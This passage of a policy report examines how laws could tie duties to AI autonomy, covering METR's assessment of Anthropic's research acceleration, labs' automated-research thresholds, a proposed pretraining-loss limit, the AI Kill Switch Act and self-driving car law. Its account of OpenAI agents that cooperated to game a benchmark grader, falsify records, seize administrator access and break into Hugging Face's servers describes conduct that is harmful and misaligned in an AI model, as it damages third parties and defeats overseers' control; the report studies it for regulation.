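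Legislators could reduce these problems by requiring every large developer to file a confidential forecast twice a year, giving the probability that its progress will double within the next 12 months. The duty would begin once that probability exceeded a set level. The regulator could compare the forecast with the company's budgets and hiring plans, and later with its actual results. EU law already requires a developer to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the conditions for systemic risk. A developer can easily know this in advance from its compute budget, but forecasting its rate of discovery would require judgement.

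The consequences of a forecast also affect how honest it is likely to be. American securities law penalises a company for leaving important risks out of a share filing, so Anthropic had a reason to announce the threshold early. It had already planned most of the safeguards that followed. If the same forecast had barred it from using its best model, its lawyers would have had a strong reason to argue for a lower number.

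State law can make a published framework enforceable, but it is unclear whether that applies to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and says it deals with statutes such as California's in separate compliance documents. To enforce the "eyes on everything" promise, an Attorney General would first have to show that it is part of the framework the law requires.

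### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. METR took no payment except free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

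Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's composite index of model ability, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

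Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that Anthropic made a single jump in spring 2026 and then continued at the old pace. A regulator without access to internal scores would also have difficulty ruling this out.

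METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. That share affects whether Anthropic has met its own threshold. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI the rate would be

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

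and the actual rate is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6 times as high. Anthropic's policy requires double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. With the same 80% share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to satisfy that condition. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, compares progress with the past rate alone and concludes that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. The disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, which a statute would have to settle.

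The largest gap in the assessment is the evidence that Anthropic removed. The company could redact anything that was not public, and METR says it redacted most of what the team had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. The concern is plausible, since a method that doubles one company's progress might do the same for a rival. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, above all how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

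METR disclosed other weaknesses. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An official inspector with a legal right of entry would not face that risk, and could read the redacted evidence without publishing it.

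### Anthropic's measures of AI-led research

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude rater placed it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% involved at least collaboration between people and AI. None of the work was fully autonomous.

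This index is closer to a measure of granted autonomy than of capability, because it records how people and AI actually divide the work. Regulators can also interpret it more easily than a rate of progress. But Claude rates its own contribution, and people may still make the most important decisions even when AI does a high share of the tasks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Inspectors could test the index by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks.

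Staff estimates of their own productivity are much weaker evidence. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That is close to the tenfold gain Cotra's calculation requires, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain earlier in the year, Redwood Research doubted, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Counting code is no better, since *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, reports eight times as many lines per engineer but warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

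A general index can also understate the research ability of a model built for that work. One internal model in the August risk report scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's composite index, a gap equal to about a month of ordinary progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, the internal model scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

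### The thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also have thresholds for automated research. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| Company and level | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
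| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates | Stronger security and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Still stronger security and a safety case |

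The same rate of progress could therefore have different consequences at different companies. A doubling meets Anthropic's threshold but is far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" level, the only threshold in the table that requires a halt. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". Its acceleration threshold depends on the effects that using a model has already had, so a forecast like Anthropic's would not meet it.

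### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that all developers could share. It is pretraining loss, the average error a model makes when it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, e^loss, which is 2.5 in this example. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens.

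Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. OpenAI would take about four months to reach a limit 0.05 below the current best loss at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

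One clear advantage of loss over training compute is that it falls when algorithms improve, even if the number of operations stays the same. Developers can also measure it before they turn the trained network into an agent, so a limit on loss could apply earlier than any test of autonomy. Pachocki conceded that loss is hard to compare between companies, is not directly tied to particular dangers, leaves out progress after pretraining, and has an unknown minimum.

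Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. First, loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so models with almost the same loss can differ widely in ability. Second, companies can change the loss figure by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. Third, a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds from the same exchange that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

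Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a loss limit useful but worse than other ways of slowing development. They also worry that developers could game the limit. For example, a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. A regulator could make gaming harder by using a secret test text and a minimum score on practical tasks, so that a model with a poor loss but strong abilities would attract attention.

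Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and other developers. These measures track the danger more directly than loss does, but a model can hide its ability to evade monitoring. Companies would also need to agree on how to estimate research acceleration before they could set a common limit on it. METR analyzed one company's scores in several ways, and the results ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

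## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents worked together to break into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. Nobody had told them to attack it, and OpenAI did not discover their role until a week after the attack ended. The attack showed directly, rather than through a benchmark, how much the agents could do on their own.

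### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with their cyber safeguards off, and meant each to work alone. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible, since OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

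On 8 July, agents began leaving one another messages inside OpenAI's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents put most of this effort into cheating on the benchmark. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that graded them worked. They believed it would check their methods as well as their answers, but OpenAI's version did not check their methods.

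The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrative control of several server clusters less than 13 hours after their first command. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage joined in.

### Ten weeks of warning signs

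Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, but did not know whose system it was. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after they ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers, and announced this the next day. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

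In a conference talk that Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI staff traced the trouble back to early May. Agents in training began leaving notes for one another that month, and around 26 May an internal team saw one of them using the notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to another message board the agents had improvised, but the responders advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing two days later. The incident response managers did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

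METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, though all the cases they detected were small experiments.

The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the events of May and a further break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR says that, except where noted, the report lost nothing important to its conclusions.

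### Duties under the laws then in force

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, said the incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on a threshold of 10^26 operations. The public evidence neither confirms nor refutes this. OpenAI describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol but has not published the training compute of either.

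Compute was not the only obstacle. Even if both models had exceeded the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had no duty to report a loss of control, because nobody was hurt. The best argument for a duty would have been that the agents used deception to get around their developer's controls. But METR found that the agents falsified records to trick an automated grader, and it saw no sign that they meant to deceive people. The law also requires that the episode show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it is debatable whether this one did. California reportedly concluded that the incident fell short of the law's reporting threshold. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would therefore probably not have made this incident reportable.

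A higher compute figure would have triggered other duties, requiring OpenAI to cover the research model in its safety framework and in its regular summaries of risk from internal use. Those summaries probably would not have mentioned the message boards, since the managers who handled incidents did not know the boards were significant.

In the EU, developers already had to report serious incidents, though the Commission could not yet fine them. The AI Act's research exclusion might cover the unreleased model, but it is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The Act could therefore apply to the roughly 5% of agents that used Sol but not to the other 95%, even though they were part of the same attack.

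Ordinary law applied regardless of how much compute was used to train the models. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But American computer crime law mostly punishes intentional or knowing access, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A civil negligence claim would be easier to make than a criminal case. In November, California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

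### Model, system or group of agents

The incident also shows how hard it is to decide what a law on autonomy should test. The research model clearly mattered, since OpenAI found that it had increasingly learned during training to probe its surroundings, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so.

But OpenAI was already testing the model when the attack happened, and the score would have been misleading. ExploitGym grades each agent on its own task, so an agent with an impossible task fails. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. So the agents that did the most on their own initiative were mostly agents the benchmark would record as failures.

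In preliminary results from its own experiments, OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that customers get. The experiments measured the model's tendency to attack, not its ability, and a thief or a careless customer could run it without those instructions.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents run at once. Suppose that 5% of agents attack infrastructure in the test software and 0.05% do so in the commercial version. These rates are invented. Among 20,000 agents, the expected number of attackers is still

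20,000 × 0.0005 = 10

and each of the ten could pass its discoveries to the rest.

METR's findings are the strongest evidence for treating the group as the relevant unit. METR believes the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents sacrificed their own tasks to run risky experiments for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of the work assignments on the board while it was active. METR did not run the experiments needed to confirm how much the cooperation helped. The agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

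A tester could measure the effect of cooperation by running 1,000 agents separately, then running another 1,000 with the same total token budget and a shared place to leave messages. Any consistent improvement would come from working together rather than from the number of attempts. This would cost far more than testing one agent, and the result would depend on how many agents the tester launched and what the agents could share.

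Testing one group of agents might still miss what earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator access, which deleting the first model would not have prevented.

### Who would bear the duty

OpenAI trained the models, built the software around them and launched the agents, so it would bear the duty whichever of these roles carried it. The choice of role matters when the roles are split between companies.

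| What the law treats as autonomous | Who bears the duty | Case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer that trained it | A customer adds software that makes an ordinary model far more capable |
| The system | The company that assembles and operates it | A small operator cannot inspect the model it has bought |
| The group | The company that launches the agents or runs the service they share | Agents from several companies meet on a public website |

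Suppose a security firm buys access to a model, builds its own scaffold and runs 1,000 agents. Under SB 53 the firm has no duties, because it hasn't trained a model. The developer has duties if the model exceeds the compute threshold, but it may not know how the firm uses the model. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the growing role of scaffolds as a reason not to regulate by model.

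The problem is worse when a model's weights are published. If the firm downloads the model and trains away its safeguards against attacking other networks, the original developer cannot detect or reverse the change. The firm might use less than 1% of the original training compute, far too little to make it the provider of a new model under the EU guidelines. A law could instead require anyone who weakens a model's safeguards to repeat the relevant safety tests.

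It is probably fairest to divide legal duties according to what each party controls. A developer can test its model with strong scaffolds and in groups before release. An operator is better placed to limit permissions, keep logs and stop agents that misbehave. If agents from several companies cooperated, each operator could be responsible for its own agents, and the owner of the shared service could be responsible for reporting what it found.

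### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The incident did not inspire the bill, although Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) links the two. The text of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

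To be covered, an AI system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at current cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. At the 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold in operations rises, while the number of operations needed for a dangerous model falls. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could take capability into account.

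The bill also covers companies that operate systems built on someone else's model, if they meet the revenue condition. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, that condition is likely to limit the bill to major developers and system builders. The security firm with 1,000 agents would probably be exempt.

Even before anything went wrong, a covered company would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The department would also consider milder measures, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its abilities.

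An AI system's conduct would trigger the emergency powers. If the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the government could order a proportionate response, including a shutdown. Covered incidents include interfering with a shutdown, hiding actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and disobeying could cost it $20 million a day.

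The Hugging Face attack might not qualify, because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a structured test throughout. The government could reply that the test ended once the agents reached another company's servers. Congress could settle this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the tester's own controlled environment.

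A shutdown switch would have worked on these agents because they still depended on OpenAI's computers. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once for reasons METR could not determine, and activity fell sharply. But OpenAI did not yet know there was an attack to stop. A switch is also little use for models with published weights, because the developer does not control the copies.

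### Incidents as legal triggers

An incident avoids several problems with tests. The agents attacked a real company with real defences, so nobody can object that the target was artificial. The evidence also doesn't depend on whether a tester found the best scaffold or whether the model was holding back. But one incident gives little idea of how often such behaviour occurs. OpenAI says this one resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

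The evidence is also less reliable than it appears, because agents that can falsify their own records can mislead an investigator, and a developer can decide what the investigator sees. METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers, and that this had affected its judgement in drafting and redacting the report. OpenAI disclosed much of what happened, but by then Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. A smaller victim with poor logs might never have noticed the break-in, and a developer that monitored its agents less would have had less to report.

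The greatest weakness is delay. SB 53's 15-day deadline shortens to 24 hours only if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. If the law had required a report of the administrator takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July, the report would have been due by 20 July, a week after the attack. A 72-hour deadline, like those in New York and Illinois, would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the agents ran their first command at Hugging Face.

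An incident trigger would be more useful if it also covered near misses inside a company, such as agents gaining access that nobody gave them. A report alone would not have stopped the attack, so the law would also have to require a pause until someone understood what had happened. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The law would need to make monitoring agents a separate duty, because developers could otherwise avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

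Near-miss reporting works only if people can still respond after the first serious failure. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If the agents had copied themselves beyond OpenAI's control, any duty triggered by the incident would have come too late. A law meant to address that danger needs a test that can trigger duties before the first escape.

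## Automation levels in road vehicle law

Road vehicle law has tied duties to degrees of autonomy since the early 2010s, well before any law on AI models. The duties apply before a car carries the public, so regulators can act before a crash. But the usual trigger is the manufacturer's statement of what it designed the car to do, rather than a measurement of the car's abilities.

### The six SAE levels

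Most of these laws borrow from J3016, a scale that engineers first published in 2014. The current version is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale divides driving into a few jobs and assigns each to the person or the system.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over when something goes wrong | Conditions |
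|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Any road a typical driver could manage |

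The "conditions", known as the operational design domain, are those the maker designed the feature for, such as certain types of road, speeds and weather. The most important step for the law is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the person can stop watching but must respond if the system alerts them to take over. A Level 4 car must be able to stop safely even if nobody responds.

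SAE International says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no practical set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The level reflects the manufacturer's design intent. A Level 3 feature remains at Level 3 even if its user falls asleep, and the user is still expected to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can have Level 2 motorway assistance and Level 4 parking.

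A system at a higher level is not necessarily more capable. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car that can handle open roads and bad weather is much harder to build. The levels therefore describe granted autonomy far more than autonomous capability. J3016 is voluntary and imposes no duties, so legislators had to add them.

### Germany and the UN rules

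Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers hand control to an automated system on public roads. Gen Re's *Revision of the Road Traffic Act Almost Paves the Way* explains that drivers could turn away from the road but remained legally in control. They had to take over when the system prompted them. The manufacturer must give a binding declaration that its system meets the legal conditions, and the car must record when the system was active. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, the amendment also doubled the cap on the vehicle holder's strict (no-fault) liability for personal injury to €10 million.

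A second amendment, in 2021, allowed cars with no driver. It defines them as vehicles that can drive themselves "within a defined operating area" (translated by the Library of Congress, 2021). The authorities must approve that area. A human "technical supervisor" replaces the driver and must be able to intervene in an emergency (Luther, *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, 2021).

The 2017 amendment shows that using a scale's terms in a statute can cause confusion. It refers to "highly or fully automated" driving, terms from a German scale of 2015. Gen Re, a reinsurer, took them to mean SAE Levels 3 and 4. But *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, says they cover only Level 3. A government bill from early 2026 would replace both terms with "automated driving".

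UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets technical requirements for one kind of Level 3 system, which keeps a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. At first it allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. In its original form, the regulation required the car to avoid hitting a vehicle that cut in front of it whenever the time left before a collision was more than

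v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, 6 is the deceleration in metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car had to avoid any collision more than about 1.2 seconds away. So vehicle law measures performance, but the declared level determines which test a car must pass.

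Performance tests like this can cover only a small share of what happens on the road. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no deadlier, a company would need to drive it without a single death for

−ln(0.05) / (1.2 × 10^−8) ≈ 250 million miles

and would have to start again after a major software change. Regulators have therefore begun to examine how the manufacturer works as well as how the car drives. New UN rules for automated driving require audited safety management over a system's whole life and proof that virtual tests are credible, UN News (2026) reports. A March session report on GlobalAutoRegs says the drafts rely more on that management system, on monitoring cars in service, and on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe.

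### Britain's self-driving test

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a self-driving test instead of the SAE levels. A vehicle passes if it was designed or adapted with the intention that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that no individual is controlling the vehicle or monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* concludes that "hands off, eyes on" driver assistance should therefore fail the test.

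The government, not the manufacturer, decides whether a vehicle passes. It must apply principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A vehicle may pass for some places but not others, so each authorisation must state where and in what circumstances the feature may be used.

Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and financial standing that must make sure the vehicle continues to pass. While the feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The user still has to be fit to drive, pay tolls and take over in time when the car signals them to. If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it and respond to problems.

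The government can suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected problem, and a single traffic infraction is enough to justify action. An infraction is anything that would be an offence if a person had been in control, regardless of that person's state of mind. California's SB 53 similarly compares the conduct of AI models with that of a person.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. The authorisation scheme was not in force in June 2026, and the government can't authorise any vehicle until its safety principles take effect. Those principles were still a draft in September, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since 15 May.

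### How a lower level avoids duties

California requires manufacturers to get permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before they test or deploy autonomous vehicles on public roads. The regulations refer to SAE Levels 3 to 5 and exclude driver assistance that a person must constantly monitor. In all three places, a manufacturer takes on much more legal responsibility if it declares that nobody needs to monitor the driving. The British column in this table matches the SAE levels only roughly, because the Act has its own categories.

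| Design | Germany | California | Britain, once the scheme is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver must watch (Level 2) | No special permit | No autonomous vehicle permit | No authorisation; driver answers for the driving |
| Person must respond when asked (Level 3) | System approval, binding declaration and data recording | Permit | Authorisation; company responsible while the feature is engaged |
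| Nobody needs to respond (Level 4) | Approved operating area and technical supervisor | Permit | Authorisation and a licensed operator |

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the cars were not legally autonomous because an engineer sat ready to take over. Within about a week, the California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved the trial to Arizona. The current edition of SAE J3016 contradicts Uber's argument, because a feature designed for Level 4 does not become Level 2 when a test driver supervises it.

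Companies can also have less suspicious reasons to keep a driver. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reports that London's first robotaxis, which Wayve runs with Uber, have ordinary private hire licences that require a human driver. As of September, nobody had used the permit for driverless services, which needs the consent of London's taxi licensing authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers criteria for that consent that go well beyond driving skill, including congestion, accessibility and dealings with emergency services.

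Declaring a higher level can also be poor business. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained approval for Level 3 systems in Germany, then announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand. The German researchers report that a lack of common international rules makes it hard to sell such cars profitably, but they do not blame legal duties for the companies' decisions.

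### The Tesla dispute

Tesla sold driver assistance under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In letters that became public in 2021, it told the DMV that its city-driving feature was Level 2 and would stay at Level 2 in the final release, because the driver would remain responsible for watching the road. This position was strong under SAE's definitions, because a level reflects design intent and Tesla said it did not intend the car to drive unsupervised.

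From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's DMV brought a case against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, arguing that the advertising was misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving since 2014 and 2016 respectively, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

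In November 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the California DMV and found that the name "Autopilot" followed an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December, the DMV announced a milder penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

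Tesla avoided suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing by 17 February 2026, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

The ruling required Tesla to correct its advertising but did not change the automation level of its features. Tesla could keep selling them without an autonomous vehicle permit, provided it told drivers to supervise them. It would have needed a permit if the features had been as autonomous as advertised.

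British law would treat such a company similarly. The self-driving test requires an intention that the car will travel autonomously, so a manufacturer that disclaims that intention never needs authorisation, however capable its car is. But the Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself. In such a case the court must assume that the car cannot, so the manufacturer can't defend its advertising by proving that the technology works.

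Some duties can also start below the main legal threshold. Since 2021, US federal regulators have required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as higher-level systems. A manufacturer that declares its system Level 2 must therefore still file reports that could show drivers are not watching the road.

### Proposed levels for AI agents

Scales of this kind are older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It cites J3016 as evidence that levels can anchor regulation. For AI agents it adopts the levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define by the role of the user:

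- **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator:** user and agent share the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
- **Observer:** the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

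Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with one agent, using the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. Like SAE, they treat autonomy as a design decision, but they want an outside body to check it. A developer would give that body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. After private tests, the body would issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool that changed the agent's behavior.

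The proposed test is less convincing because it measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the certificate is supposed to limit how far the agent acts without asking. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its score falls short of a pass mark, a person gives it more and more help until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. Suppose an agent scores 70% alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice as well. With a pass mark of 65% it is an observer-level agent, with 80% an approver-level one, and with 90% a consultant-level one. A reckless agent that never asks anyone anything, and fails most of its tasks, would not reach the observer level.

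Feng and colleagues also point out that under companies' safety frameworks, an agent that cannot earn money alone may look safer than one that can, but the two pose similar risks if the first needs only a single click of approval to succeed. For the same reason, certifying an agent at a low autonomy level offers some protection against the agent's mistakes but very little against a criminal user, who would give the approval.

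The vocabulary is not settled either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's scale with one by Morris and colleagues, which is based on the agent's role, and another by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which is based on task performance. The "consultant" is the AI at level 2 of Morris's scale, but the user at level 3 of Feng's. A statute that placed duties on "consultant-level agents" could cause the same confusion as Germany's term "fully automated" driving.

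### Why agents are harder to classify than cars

SAE can divide driving into a few jobs because every trip involves the same ones. A general-purpose agent might fix software and then negotiate a contract, and the same amount of supervision could be excessive for one task and far too little for the other. Legislators could set a level for each type of task, but users will keep finding tasks outside the list.

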